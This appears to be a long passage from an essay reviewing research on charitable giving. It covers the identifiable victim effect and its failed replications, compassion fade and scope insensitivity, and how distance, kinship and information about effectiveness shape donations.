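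The two appeals differed in more than whether they identified a victim, however. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, point out that only Rokia's appeal had a picture, and that it told a story while the other was a list of bullet points. Rokia's appeal also explained how the money would help, and it concerned a child, whereas the figures covered adults too. Any of these differences could have raised donations, and some have little to do with identity. For example, most donors would like to know what their money will do, whoever receives it.

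### One sick child or eight

In 2005, Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov tested whether identifying victims also increases giving when they are in a group. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) describes their experiment and repeats it. In the original, about 120 people, mostly or entirely students at the Hebrew University, read about either one sick child or eight, who would die unless someone raised the money for a very expensive drug. Some readers also saw names, ages and a photograph. All said how much they would be willing to give.

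Identification made people more willing to give when there was one child but not when there were eight, a pattern called the *singularity effect*. A further experiment with real money gave similar results. Kogut and Ritov suggested that people see an individual, but not a group, as a coherent unit, and so feel more distress about one child. The distress ratings were consistent with this explanation, but people who reported more sympathy and compassion were not reliably more willing to give.

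The singularity effect also seems to depend on people seeing only one of the options. Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024) note in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* that people who consider one child and eight children side by side typically prefer to help the eight. People who offer more for the single child have not compared the two options, so they are not expressing a view that one life matters more than eight.

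### The average effect

Lee and Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis of 41 results on identified victims found an average correlation of 0.05 between identification and helping, which corresponds to a d of about 0.10. In Pittsburgh, where the standard deviation was about $2.30, an effect of that size would have meant a difference of 23 cents rather than 60. Lee and Feeley excluded Small and Loewenstein's experiments because they judged that the recipients were not really victims. Their average therefore covers names, photographs and stories, and has little bearing on whether people help more simply because someone has already been singled out.

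The results did show a singularity pattern. The average correlation was 0.10 in the 33 comparisons that identified a single person and −0.09 in the eight that identified a group. Lee and Feeley also concluded that the effect was most dependable for a photographed child who was poor through no fault of their own. That conclusion is less secure, because although the effect was statistically significant in studies with photographs (0.07) and not in those without (0.01), the difference could easily be due to chance.

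An average of published results will be too high if studies that find no effect tend to go unpublished. Lee and Feeley checked for this bias and found no cause for concern. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalysed the same results with a method that allows for selective publication, and found moderate evidence that it had occurred. The corrected average was 0.002, and the data were about fifteen times more probable if there was no effect than if there was one. The three most powerful studies in the set had all found almost no effect, including one with 12,802 participants and a correlation of 0.004. When results vary as much as these did, a conventional meta-analysis gives small studies far more weight than their size alone would justify, so a few large effects from small samples can raise the average.

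### Repeating the experiments

Hart and his colleagues ran a version of the Rokia experiment without the faults they had listed. They wrote a single appeal about hunger and changed only whether it was about "Rokia" or girls across Kenya. Each version came with a photograph of a child, a map, or no picture. The 1,085 American participants said how much of a $50 prize they would donate if they won it. Neither the number of victims nor the picture made a difference to what they offered or how they felt about the appeal. In an earlier experiment with 924 people, it had made no difference whether the appeal described one poor single mother, five, millions, or one alongside the statistics.

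Null results like these do not prove that there is no effect. Hart and colleagues estimated that each experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.11, about twice the average that Lee and Feeley reported. The experiments could have missed a tiny benefit from identification, but they probably would have detected an effect as large as the early ones.

Maier and colleagues repeated the 2007 comparison directly, but with hypothetical donations. Whether the victim was identified explained between 0 and 0.3% of the variation in what people said they would give. If people don't favour Rokia in the first place, teaching them about the effect can't correct much.

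Kogut and Ritov's experiment also failed to replicate. Of the 2,003 Americans who completed Majumder and colleagues' version, 1,835 remained after exclusions. Participants imagined having just earned $5 and said how much of it they would give. The amount did not depend on whether there was one child or eight, on whether readers saw names and photographs, or on the combination of the two. People also reported similar distress and compassion in all these conditions.

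The $5 limit may have left too little room for differences to show. The average offer was about $3, and in one condition more than a third of people offered the full amount. The original experiment let people name any amount. But the same $5 scale did detect a fairly small difference by nationality, with people offering less to identified children with Russian names, described as Russian, than to identified American children (d = 0.24). This makes the limit a less likely explanation for the null result.

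### Conflicting advice for charities

The people in these experiments knew they were taking part in research, and most were not giving away their own money. Studies of real appeals avoid both problems. Hart and colleagues cite one, Lesner and Rasmussen (2014), which compared mailed fundraising letters about an identifiable victim with letters giving statistics and found no difference in how donors responded.

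The newest survey of the field, *The Science of Philanthropy Cleanup*, reaches a similar conclusion. René Bekkers and colleagues at VU Amsterdam released it as a working paper in July 2026, and Lake (2026) describes it in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*. The working paper collects attempts to repeat earlier findings about charitable giving, about 60% of which reached the same conclusion as the original. The effects of asking people directly for money and of matching their gifts held up, but the identifiable victim effect failed in field experiments and in a registered report, a kind of study that a journal accepts before anyone knows the results. The working paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and because it collects existing studies, its conclusion may partly rest on some of the same evidence.

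However, *What Works to Increase Charitable Donations?* (Saeri, Slattery and colleagues, 2026) lists emphasising individual beneficiaries among the four methods with the most robust support. It combines 21 systematic reviews that together cover 1,339 studies and more than two million people, so it might seem to outweigh a few failed replications.

This recommendation, though, rests on a single review, published by Butts and colleagues in 2019, which found a correlation of 0.13. That review mainly compared smaller numbers of victims with larger ones, so it is more relevant to compassion fade, the claim that people help less as the number in need grows, than to identification. The 21 reviews do not include Lee and Feeley's meta-analysis, which found a much lower correlation. The article is also less current than its date suggests, because the last search for reviews took place in March 2021,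 before Maier, Majumder and Moche published their results. Saeri and colleagues themselves warn that many of the reviews neglected publication bias. A fundraiser choosing between the two pieces of advice should probably follow the one based on the replications.

### Why the early and late results differ

The most obvious possible explanation for the reversal is the switch from real to hypothetical donations, which may hide a small effect but can't explain all of it. Small and her colleagues let people give away dollars they had just earned, while most of the later studies asked people what they would do. Hypothetical giving costs nothing, and someone who would give the full amount to anybody can't give more to Rokia. Lee and Feeley did find a slightly higher correlation when people gave actual money (0.08). But Kogut and Ritov found their effect with hypothetical donations, and Lesner and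 Rasmussen found no effect in letters that asked for real ones.

Selective publication explains more of it. With 38 people in each group, roughly the size of Small and Loewenstein's laboratory experiment, a difference has to reach a d of about 0.46 to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.10, any significant result from an experiment of that size must exaggerate it more than fourfold, and if journals prefer significant results, the exaggerated ones are those that get published. This can happen without any cheating, although some errors also favour positive results. Bekkers's team ran automatic checks on papers about giving and found that 13% contained a mistake that changed whether a result was significant. Seven in ten of those mistakes favoured the researchers' own hypothesis.

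People may also have changed. Charities have put hungry children on posters for decades, and a picture that moved students in 2003 could strike a paid survey-taker today as a familiar technique. Majumder and colleagues think this unlikely because they know of other findings from the 1980s and 1990s that still replicate. Those findings suggest that effects don't generally disappear with time, but the public has seen so much charity advertising that its response to these pictures could still have changed.

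Different people may also respond in opposite ways. A research note from the European Research Network on Philanthropy (ERNOP, 2026) summarises three experiments and a survey on concrete and abstract appeals. Abstract appeals worked better with donors who care about impartiality. Donors who value loyalty highly responded better to concrete appeals, but only in two of the four studies. If this is right, an average effect close to zero could hide two real effects that cancel out, and which effect a study found would depend on the mix of people in its sample. The result would need replicating before anyone relied on it, since a search for subgroups usually turns up some difference.

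Finally, the studies may not all have tested the same thing. In most of Moche's experiments, the money was for twenty poor children at a kindergarten, and identification meant adding a picture of one of them. Donors could not give to that child alone. Rokia's donors, by contrast, thought they were helping Rokia. Hart and colleagues mention earlier research in which identified victims attracted more help only when the gift went to the victim rather than to a wider group. This difference could explain some of Moche's results, but not Majumder's, where the photographed child was the one who needed the drug.

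Small samples, selective publication and badly matched appeals probably account for most of what the early studies found. Identifying the victim may still increase giving slightly when real donors can give real money to a single photographed child. The later teams varied names, pictures and stories, so they did not test Small and Loewenstein's finding that people give more when the recipient has merely been picked in advance.

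### Stronger feelings, similar gifts

Identifying a victim sometimes changes what people say they feel. Moche and colleagues ran five experiments with nearly 8,000 people, all using hypothetical donations. In several of them, they also measured distress by asking people to rate, from 1 to 7, how worried, upset and sad the appeal had made them.

| What the identified appeal included | Average gift without it, and with it | Distress without it, and with it |
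|---|---|---|
| A photograph of one girl | $73 and $64 | Not measured |
| The same photograph, in a second experiment | $79 and $65 | 3.9 and 3.8 |
| The photograph and a short story about "Laura", aged four | $79 and $98 | 3.9 and 4.5 |
| The photograph and story, plus a task of vividly imagining a child with no Christmas present | No reliable difference | 3.9 and 4.6 |
| A letter from the parents of a girl who had died of cancer | $71 and $56 | 4.8 and 5.0 |

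(In the second experiment, a separate group of people rated their feelings.)

Only one difference in giving was reliable. People who read the parents' letter offered less than those who read a plain description of the hospital's work, even though they were more upset. They may have offered less because the girl in the letter was already dead, so no donation could help her. An earlier study had found that the same material increased giving.

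The rise in distress is the best-supported part of the effect, but it doesn't always occur. A photograph alone had no effect on people's feelings in Moche's second experiment, and neither Hart nor Majumder found any difference in emotion between one victim and many. A personal story, or several minutes spent picturing an unhappy child, does seem to make people sadder, as one would expect.

The small effect of sadness on giving is more surprising, because Kogut and Ritov's explanation depends on sadness leading people to give, and so does the idea that an emotional alarm makes people wade into the pond. Moche and her colleagues did find one sign of a connection. In the experiment with the imagining task, people who rated their feelings before deciding on a gift offered $60 on average, compared with $46 for those who decided first. Perhaps the questions made people consult their feelings when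 they otherwise would not have. People may also have inferred from the questions that a decent person ought to feel something and act on it.

These results are a problem for both the missing-cue claim and the misfiring claim, because each implies that an appeal with a face should do much better than one without. People who read only about "20 children from low-income families" offered about as much as people who also saw a photograph of one of them. Defenders of either claim can reply that a small photograph on a laptop is a weak cue compared with a child in the water or several minutes of film from Korem. That is a fair reply, but anyone who makes it can no longer cite the photograph in the envelope as evidence for their view.

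Participants in the experiments have also agreed to read about somebody's suffering, and a researcher is paying them to finish. Most appeals never get that much attention. In 1984, the faces in Amin's film could have helped a great deal to get the famine onto the evening news, even if they would have added nothing to donations from people who already knew the facts.

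## Numbers of victims and the effectiveness of aid

Showing donors one named child seems to make little difference to what they give, and most disasters have many victims. If every life counts equally, saving ten people is worth ten times as much as saving one. Few people's responses grow that fast, and psychologists have named three ways they fall short, which writers often confuse. *Scope insensitivity* is concern or giving that hardly changes with the number of people affected. *Psychophysical numbing* is concern that rises with the number, but by less for each additional life. *Compassion fade* is concern that falls as the number rises, so that eight sick children get less help than one.

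### Three curves

A single formula covers all three. Suppose someone would pay £10 to save one person and £10 × n^k to save n people, where k measures how strongly the number affects them. (The values of k in the table are only illustrations.)

| People saved | 1 | 2 | 8 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every life counts equally (k = 1) | £10 | £20 | £80 | £1,000 |
| Psychophysical numbing (k = 0.5) | £10 | £14 | £28 | £100 |
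| Scope insensitivity (k = 0) | £10 | £10 | £10 | £10 |
| Compassion fade (k = −0.15) | £10 | £9 | £7 | £5 |

People affected by psychic numbing value each additional life saved less than the one before. For example, they might pay £10 to save the first person but only about 50p more to save the hundredth. With compassion fade, the total amount people would give falls as the number of victims rises, so someone might pay half as much to save a hundred people as to save one.

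Even if a donor valued every life equally, her gifts would level off as the number of victims rose, because her money is limited. A bigger crisis is also not in itself a reason to give more. If a mosquito net costs £2, a £10 gift buys five nets whether a thousand families need them or a million do. The donor should care about how many people her own gift will help, but experiments on the size of a tragedy often leave that number unclear.

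### Oiled birds and refugee camps

The usual example of scope insensitivity is a survey from the early 1990s, in which William Desvousges and his colleagues asked Americans how much they would pay to cover ponds of waste oil where migrating birds were drowning. Three groups read that the covers would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year, and their average answers were $80, $78 and $88 respectively. A hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the average payment by a tenth, which makes k about 0.02.

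This result is only weak evidence that people ignore numbers. The questionnaire also described the birds as a share of the whole population, and even the largest number was only about 2%, so people who thought in percentages saw little difference. Each person also saw only one of the numbers, and it is hard to judge whether 20,000 birds is a lot without another number to compare it with.

The name "psychophysical numbing" comes from experiments that David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues published in 1997. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, introduce them with a choice between saving 4,500 lives out of 11,000 and saving 4,500 out of 250,000. The original participants preferred the first option, which saves a larger proportion. The numbing curve predicts this if people apply it to the deaths that remain. With k = 0.5, the weight of the deaths is the square root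 of their number, so reducing 11,000 deaths to 6,500 lowers the weight by 24, from about 105 to 81. Reducing 250,000 deaths to 245,500 lowers it by only 4.5, from 500 to 495.5, so the same 4,500 lives seem worth less than a fifth as much.

Ziano and colleagues repeated two of the original experiments in five rounds of data collection, with 4,799 people in Britain and the United States. One experiment replicated both times, and the number at risk accounted for 62% and 24% of the relevant variation in people's answers, compared with 55% in the original. The other gave the opposite result all three times, with people preferring to save the smaller proportion. Ziano and colleagues suggest that the result may depend on how people compare the options, their politics, and what they know about the countries involved. People could also reasonably think that the larger camp needs help more. If a change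 of procedure reverses the result, people can't be applying one fixed curve to human lives.

### From one child to two

Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014), in *Compassion Fade*, made the stronger claim that concern can start to fall with the second victim. They asked Swedish students to give to Rokia, to a boy named Moussa, or to both. Students who read about one child offered an average of 37.7 crowns out of a possible 70, and those who read about both offered 26.3. With real money, the averages were 24.5 and 21.5. That smaller difference is significant at the usual threshold only in a one-tailed test, which ignores the possibility that two children might have received more.

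In another experiment, 107 students saw appeals for one, two and eight children in separate blocks, while electrodes recorded activity in the cheek muscle used to smile. Gifts fell from 24.9 crowns for one child to 23.4 for two and 21.3 for eight (k of about −0.08). The cheek muscle was most active for the single child, which the researchers took as a sign of pleasant feeling.

Västfjäll and colleagues also found that the decline disappeared when the children were presented as a family. They asked a further 131 students what they would give to one child, to two or eight unrelated children, or to the same children photographed together as a family. Offers for unrelated children fell from 31.8 crowns for one to 20.0 for eight, but a family of eight received 32.1. The researchers concluded that people feel for a family as they would for a single person. However, the students also thought the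 family of eight needed help more than the eight unrelated children did, and each group had only about 26 students.

Västfjäll and colleagues also looked for the effect in choices about deaths, asking 559 American students to choose between two plans for dealing with a chemical leak. One plan had equal chances of leading to 40 or 60 deaths. The other had equal chances of leading to 150 deaths or none, and about half the students chose it. When one named engineer would die even in the riskier plan's better outcome, only 34% chose that plan, although its average toll had risen only from 75 to 75.5. With three named engineers, the figure was 40%. The team sees this as a special aversion to a single identified death. But the change also removed any chance that everybody would survive, which many students had given as their reason for choosing the riskier plan.

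Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne had proposed a different explanation in 2011. They argued that people expect the suffering of a large group to overwhelm them, and so dampen their feelings in advance. In one experiment, people felt less compassion for a group than for one victim only if they expected a request for money. In another, only people who were good at controlling their emotions felt less for the group. People told to let themselves feel whatever emotions arose did not feel less for the group. If this explanation is right, people can feel more for a group but avoid doing so because it might be expensive.

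Västfjäll and colleagues doubt this explanation because unpleasant feelings did not predict gifts in their data. Pleasant feelings did, and these fell as the number of children rose. But in the experiment with real money, students rated their feelings about donating after deciding how much to give, and giving generously may itself make people feel better.

The early literature, taken as a whole, supported compassion fade. Meier (2023) reports in *Compassion for all* that the 2019 meta-analysis by Butts and colleagues combined 41 studies and found that people intended to give, and gave, less help to larger groups of victims. They also expected less pleasure from helping a larger group and thought they would achieve less. In more recent large replications by Hart, Majumder and their colleagues, the number of victims made no difference. Bekkers (2026) notes in *PREreview of Heterogeneity in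 charitable giving preferences from over 2 million decisions* that research since the meta-analysis has reached very different conclusions.

### Appeals seen side by side

Butts and colleagues left out studies in which people compared groups of different sizes, although donors often choose among several causes. Visitors to GoFundMe, for instance, see a grid of projects, each with a picture. Meier used 64,024 of these projects, from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, to test compassion fade outside the laboratory. He used software to count the people in each project's main picture, then compared projects in the same category with similar descriptions.

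A study published in a journal in 2025 is the best evidence so far that compassion fade doesn't carry over to ordinary giving. None of its 256 statistical models linked more people in a picture to significantly less money. For pictures of up to twelve people, each additional person was associated with about $25 more in most models. This result was not consistent across countries, and in many of the models the difference could have been due to chance.

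Meier's result is not evidence that donors value every life equally. The average project raised $4,390, so $25 is an increase of about half a per cent, and a response that small is very close to scope insensitivity. Meier also counted the people in the picture, who may not be the people the money was for. A picture of a whole family may raise more because each member has friends who see the page, in which case the number of victims would not explain the increase.

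Comparison seems to make people more responsive to numbers. Meier cites an experiment by Christopher Hsee and colleagues in which people would give twice as much to save 200 polar bears as to save 100 when they saw both options, but the same amount when they saw only one. Most people agree that the number ought to matter, but they have trouble judging a number on its own. A technique called unit asking gives donors a comparison by having them consider what they would give to help one person before they decide about the whole group. Lake lists it among the fundraising methods that have held up in replications.

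Västfjäll's students are an exception, since each saw appeals for one, two and eight children and still gave less to the larger groups. They saw the groups in blocks, one after another, so they could not compare them directly.

### What donors do with facts about effectiveness

Charities differ enormously in how many people they help per pound, so a donor who cares about numbers can do much more good by choosing well than by giving a little extra. But the number of lives saved per pound is hard to judge without a comparison, whereas an administration share of 5% sounds good on its own. *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* (Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues, 2014) found that people who saw a single charity gave more if it spent little on administration, however many lives it saved per dollar. When people saw two charities together, they paid attention to the lives saved.

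In *Factors impacting effective altruism*, a registered report, Chan and Feldman (2025) repeated a set of studies by Jonathan Baron and Ewa Szymanska. They asked 1,403 Americans to divide an imaginary donation between two charities. In one case, both prevented five deaths per $1,000, but one spent $200 of that on advertising and the other $100. On average, people gave 75% to the charity that spent less on advertising. They also favoured a charity with lower past costs, even though both would do equal good with new money. Across the studies, the average allocation was 0.70 standard deviations from an even split for overheads and 0.59 for past costs.

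These are large effects, but the preferences do no harm when both charities save the same number of lives. The items on spreading donations are more informative because a wrong choice there means fewer lives saved. When one charity could save a life for $10,000 and the other for $12,500, people gave an average of 19% to the more expensive one, which would reduce the number of lives saved by about 4%. Some of the 19% may be due to carelessness, since nobody could give the more expensive charity less than 0% and so every careless answer raised the average. In a similar item, people gave almost the same answers when asked for the right division and for the most efficient one, which suggests that many of those who split the money did not realise that this would do less good.

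Chan and Feldman added an item about reputation, expecting people to favour a charity that published its donors' names and gifts. People instead preferred the charity that kept donors anonymous, by about half a standard deviation. This result fits poorly with the idea that people give to be seen, though donors may want their friends to know they gave without wanting the amount published online.

People do say that effectiveness matters to them. *Meta-analyses on charitable giving clarify evidence for empathic and effective altruism* (Hornsey, Spence and Chapman, 2026) combined 416 results from 124 papers. Giving had a correlation of 0.42 with how effective people thought it was or how much they valued effectiveness. When researchers manipulated effectiveness, the correlation was 0.03 (margin of error −0.10 to 0.17). Empathy had an average correlation of 0.25 with giving.

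The gap between 0.42 and 0.03 probably has more than one cause. People who already like a charity tend to give to it and to believe it does good work, so the larger correlation can arise even if nobody chooses a charity for its effectiveness. The manipulations may also have been weak. If participants read about only one charity and couldn't judge the figure they were given, they couldn't act on that figure, however much they cared about effectiveness. Hornsey and colleagues conclude that people may see themselves as effective altruists but give like empathic ones. The correlation with empathy calls for the same caution, because in Moche's experiments a sadder story did not reliably lead to larger gifts.

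Agreeing with impartial principles does not guarantee effective giving, even among effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* reports that those who endorsed impartiality more strongly were no more likely to choose the higher-impact cause when real money was involved. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* found that effective altruists with greater empathic ability gave more to effective charities.

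### Splitting a gift between two charities

In *Boosting the impact of charitable giving with donation bundling and micromatching* (2023), Lucius Caviola and Joshua Greene tried to raise effective giving without asking donors to give up the causes they love. In the main experiment, 895 Americans named their favourite charity and then read about one that treats children for parasitic worms. They learned that experts considered this second charity about 100 times more effective than a typical one. Participants could keep $100 or give some or all of it away, and the researchers carried out one randomly chosen participant's decision.

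When people had to choose between their favourite charity and the effective one, 82% chose their favourite. When they could also split the gift equally, 52% did so, and average giving to the effective charity rose 76%, from $8.23 to $14.51. Total giving did not change significantly, so the extra $6 came mostly from the favourites' share. If the experts' estimate is even roughly right, that money did many times more good at the effective charity than it would have done at the favourites.

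A liking for variety can't fully explain this. In a second experiment, people chose which of three charities to pair with their favourite, and 56% picked whichever one the researchers had described as highly effective. In a third, people cared a good deal about giving their favourite charity a substantial share, but much less about giving it more than that. Raising its share of the split gift from 10% to 40% led another 15% of participants to choose the split, whereas raising it from 60% to 90% added only 5%. The curve flattens as it does in psychophysical numbing, but here the flattening helps the effective charity, because giving a favourite half the gift feels almost as good as giving it the whole amount.

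Reputation may also favour splitting, which may be one reason why even people who want to look generous seldom give everything to the most useful charity. Other participants thought that donors who split their gift were warmer than those who gave everything to the effective charity, and more competent than those who gave everything to a favourite.

Caviola and Greene also offered to add money to people's gifts: 5% if they gave everything to their favourite charity, 25% if they split the gift equally, and 50% if they gave everything to the effective charity. Donations to the effective charity rose by a further 55%, or $9.70 per person, while the added money came to $3.73 per person. They then built a website, Giving Multiplier, where donors can split their gifts between a favourite and an effective charity, and can also contribute to the fund that adds money to other people's gifts. In its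 first 14 months it raised more than $1.5 million, of which more than $1 million went to effective charities, and 73% of donors said they had not previously heard of the effective charity they gave to. By October 2024 the site was adding between 9% and 90% if at least a tenth of the gift went to a recommended charity, according to the EA Forum's *Giving Multiplier*.

The website had no comparison group, as Caviola and Greene point out, and people who seek it out may be unusually open to persuasion. The technique also made no difference among Indian participants. Even without the option to split, 42% of them chose the effective charity, compared with 18% of Americans, so the strength of people's attachment to their favourite charities evidently varies between countries.

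### An evolved blind spot or a general limit

The evolutionary explanation for insensitivity to numbers is that our ancestors lived in small groups and never had the chance to save a thousand people. Greene told Sean Carroll, in the interview *Joshua Greene on Morality, Psychology, and Trolley Problems*, that moral feelings evolved because they let members of a group cooperate. If so, natural selection would not have favored feelings that kept growing stronger once the number of victims passed the size of the group.

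But this argument applies only to large numbers. For small numbers, the theory of kin selection predicts the opposite, because benefits to relatives add up. If a risk is worth taking for one sibling, a risk up to eight times as great is worth taking for eight siblings in the same danger. Parents who were no more alarmed when two of their children were drowning than when one was would have left fewer descendants. Our ancestors must often have seen two or more people in trouble at once, so if concern really does fall when a second child is added, life in small groups doesn't explain why.

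General limits in how people judge magnitudes explain more of the evidence, with fewer assumptions, than an evolved lack of concern for distant strangers. One extra candle makes an obvious difference in a dark room and almost none in a bright one. Similarly, a gain of £200 feels less than twice as good as a gain of £100. The brain that judges brightness and money this way also evolved, but nobody attributes these judgements to our ancestors having lived among relatives. The same limits would explain why people hardly distinguish 2,000 birds from 200,000, even though birds were never kin or partners in exchange. They would also explain why numbers matter more when people can compare them. If people lacked concern for large groups of strangers, showing them a second group of a different size should make little difference.

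These limits can make a response level off as the number of victims grows, but they can't make it fall, so compassion fade would need another cause, such as the dampening of feelings that Cameron and Payne describe. However, given the failed replications and the GoFundMe data, the response may not fall.

Researchers could compare the two accounts by asking the same people about one, two, eight and a hundred cousins, strangers, birds and pound coins. If responses flattened at the same rate for all four, a general limit would be enough to explain this. If the limit is an evolved one on sympathy, responses should flatten faster for strangers than for cousins or coins.

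## Distance, kinship and news coverage

Greene thinks nearness itself triggers the alarm people feel at a child drowning in the pond. But a distant victim is usually also out of sight, within reach of other helpers and a member of another nation, and donors can't check that their money arrived. Any of these could make people less willing to help, even if distance itself had no effect.

The presence of other possible helpers matters even at close range. In 1968 John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom with a participant, actually a recording, who seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who believed that nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed that four others were listening, though the victim seemed equally near to both groups.

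### The typhoon again

Jay Musen's typhoon experiment, in which 68% of people who imagined being visitors but only 34% of those who imagined being at home felt obliged to give, removed some of these differences. Giving What We Can, an organisation that asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, retells the scenario in more detail. The visitor is in a well-stocked cottage on a hill and can't travel down to the coast because of the storm, so giving money is the only way to help. A relief effort is already under way, so the visitor isn't the only possible helper. In the version set at home, a friend with a smartphone is in the cottage instead.

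The two versions still differ in more than distance. The visitor is a guest in the stricken country and was nearly a victim of the same storm. The person at home has no such tie, and has a friend there who could give instead. Many people would say that the friend should give first. So the gap between the two groups may be due more to these differences than to distance.

In five experiments published in 2013, Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann tested whether distance itself affects how strongly people think someone is obliged to help a stranger. They varied the distance between the two while trying to hold constant what usually changes with it: how directly the potential helper learns of the need, whether the two belong to the same group, and how much good the help would do. With these factors controlled, distance had no effect on people's judgements. Nagel and Waldmann also used Bayesian statistics,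 which can show that the data favour "no difference" over "some difference", whereas an ordinary significance test can only fail to find a difference.

In a later series of experiments, Nagel and Waldmann kept the helper far away and moved only the means of helping, such as equipment the helper could control. People saw a stronger obligation to help when the equipment was near the victims, partly because they assumed the help would work better. An alarm triggered by a victim's closeness to the helper wouldn't easily explain this result. However, the experiments measured people's opinions about obligation rather than what they actually gave.

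### Sharing money with refugees

Konow, Kühl and Szech (2026), in *The kindness of strangers*, measured actual giving. Late in 2015, when Germany was taking in large numbers of refugees, they recruited 155 students in Karlsruhe. Each student could keep €15 or split it equally with refugees at a local camp. All of them walked the same distance from a meeting point to one of two seminar rooms, one about 0.2 miles from the camp and the other about two miles. Both rooms were close enough to the camp that being in one rather than the other gave students little reason to think the refugees were needier, more foreign or harder to reach.

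In the nearer room 75% shared their money, compared with 59% in the farther room. The difference is significant only in a one-tailed test. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.09.

A third group went to the nearer room by a path that led past the camp, and nearly all of them saw refugees on the way. Only about 55% of this group shared. If people give more when they can see who needs help, this group should have been the most generous, but it was reliably less generous than the students who were just as near and saw nobody. Konow and colleagues had some reason to expect this. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, an experiment by Catherine Eckel and others found that people in Texas, where many of the displaced had gone, gave less to the victims than people in Minnesota. But seeing a camp is different from seeing someone in distress, and the students may have noticed that the refugees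 had beds and hot meals.

In a second experiment, 120 students in a laboratory could give any part of €15 to people in need at 0.2, 0.6 or two miles. The line that best fits their gifts is

gift = €6.42 − €2.63 × ln(distance in miles + 1)

which gives about €5.90 at 0.2 miles and €3.50 at two miles. This result is fragile as well, because the effect is no longer significant after adjustment for a dozen personal characteristics.

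The explanation Konow and colleagues offer is that moral concerns, like objects, look smaller from further off. In a simplified version of their model, a donor with X to spend chooses the gift x that makes

u(X − x) + σ(δ) × h(x)

as large as possible. Here u is the value to the donor of the money kept, h is the moral value of the gift, and σ is a weight that shrinks as the distance δ grows, quickly at first and then more slowly. When the recipient is farther away, σ is smaller, so the last euro of the gift is worth less to the donor than a euro kept, and the donor gives less.

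The evidence for σ is weak. Students felt less responsible for people farther away, but those who felt more responsible did not give reliably more. The link became significant only after the researchers replaced each student's answer with the average answer of everyone who had given the same amount. This step is doubtful because it groups students by how much they gave, which is what responsibility is supposed to explain.

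In a third experiment, the recipients were between six and 6,000 miles away, in cities described as about as prosperous as Karlsruhe. Distance had no significant effect on how much the 200 students gave, and the average gift at each of the five distances was higher than the average at two miles in the second experiment. Students who guessed that the recipients' country had more poverty gave more, which may have hidden some effect of distance. In a survey of 167 people, most thought that recipients outside the city would be needier and that a given sum would do them more good, but also that the charity was more likely to be corrupt. The first two beliefs encourage giving to distant people and the third discourages it, which may be why earlier studies of distance and giving had such different results. Some found more giving to local charities, some found more to distant ones, and others found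 no pattern.

Konow and colleagues conclude that distance reduces giving but that other factors obscure this over long ranges. That may be true, but their model also predicts very little change over long ranges, so the third experiment was a weak test of it. Long ranges matter most for comparing the pond and the envelope. Moving the recipients from the next town to another continent did not reduce gifts, as it should have if distance alone made people throw the letter away.

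### Generosity and social distance

A sister in Australia is far away but close in another sense, while the man in the flat downstairs may be almost a stranger. *Social distance* is how far someone is from you in this second sense, and *social discounting* is the fall in generosity as it grows. Bryan Jones and Howard Rachlin measured it in 2006 by asking people to imagine a list of the hundred people closest to them, with the dearest at number 1 and a mere acquaintance at number 100. People then chose between various sums for themselves and $75 for the person at a given place on the list. The sum at which they switched shows how much they would give up for that person to get $75. It follows a curve called a hyperbola:

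v = V/(1 + kN)

V is the amount the other person gets, N is that person's place on the list, v is what the chooser will give up, and k measures how steeply generosity falls.

*Social discounting and anti-/pro-sociality*, a meta-analysis with new replications, supports the hyperbolic shape and puts the average logarithm of k at −2.37. If that is a natural logarithm, which would fit the values from individual studies, k is about 0.093. For the tenth person on the list, v is 75/(1 + 0.93), or about $39.

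| Place on the list | 1 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given up so that this person gets $75 | $69 | $39 | $26 | $13 | $7 |

Most of the fall in generosity occurs among family and close friends. If generosity instead fell by the same percentage with each place on the list, and the amounts for the first and tenth people stayed as they are in the table, people would give up only about 13 cents for the hundredth person. With a hyperbola, they would still give up $7 for that person, whom they barely know.

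The list mixes relatives with friends, so the curve alone can't separate kin selection from reciprocity. In 2008 Rachlin and Jones asked about relatives and friends separately, and found that people would give up more for a relative than for an unrelated person at the same place on the list, as we would expect if kinship has an effect beyond closeness. But the meta-analysis also found less discounting in countries with high relational mobility, where people can easily form new relationships and leave old ones. A stranger there is more likely to become a partner in exchange, so this result fits reciprocity better, though it only just reached significance (p = 0.045).

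The task seems to measure real generosity. The meta-analysis found no sign that discounting differs between real and hypothetical rewards. People whose generosity falls more steeply with social distance also tend to help less in other ways, although the correlation is modest (−0.23). People who have given a kidney to a stranger discount much less than others.

Extending the curve to Ethiopia would be a mistake. With the same k, someone at place one million would be worth less than a tenth of a cent, and donors in 1984 gave much more than that. The people on the list also aren't in need. The choice is about who gets a windfall, and a person may reasonably prefer that her sister get it while thinking differently about famine.

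### Three strangers, or six

*Heterogeneity in charitable giving preferences from over 2 million decisions worldwide*, a preprint, does include need in the choice. About 257,000 people in 203 countries played an online game and made more than 2.7 million decisions about whom to help. Some choices were between money for themselves and saving a relative, and others were between different numbers of strangers. The help included meals, medicine and clean water. On average, helping three strangers outweighed even the strongest effects of giving to oneself, and helping six outweighed even the strongest effects of giving to a relative. The pattern held across cultures.

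Kin selection fits only part of this. As it predicts, players put one relative ahead of one stranger. But Hamilton's rule gives a stranger no weight, so no number of strangers should outweigh a relative. The rule also gives a brother or a daughter half the weight of oneself. If a relative is worth about six strangers and the player about three, the players gave a relative about twice their own weight. (The conversion is rough, because it assumes that helping six strangers is worth six times as much as helping one.) Someone who accepts the misfiring claim could say that kindness which evolved for kin now extends to strangers, but then that extension explains the numbers, and kin selection explains only the preference for family.

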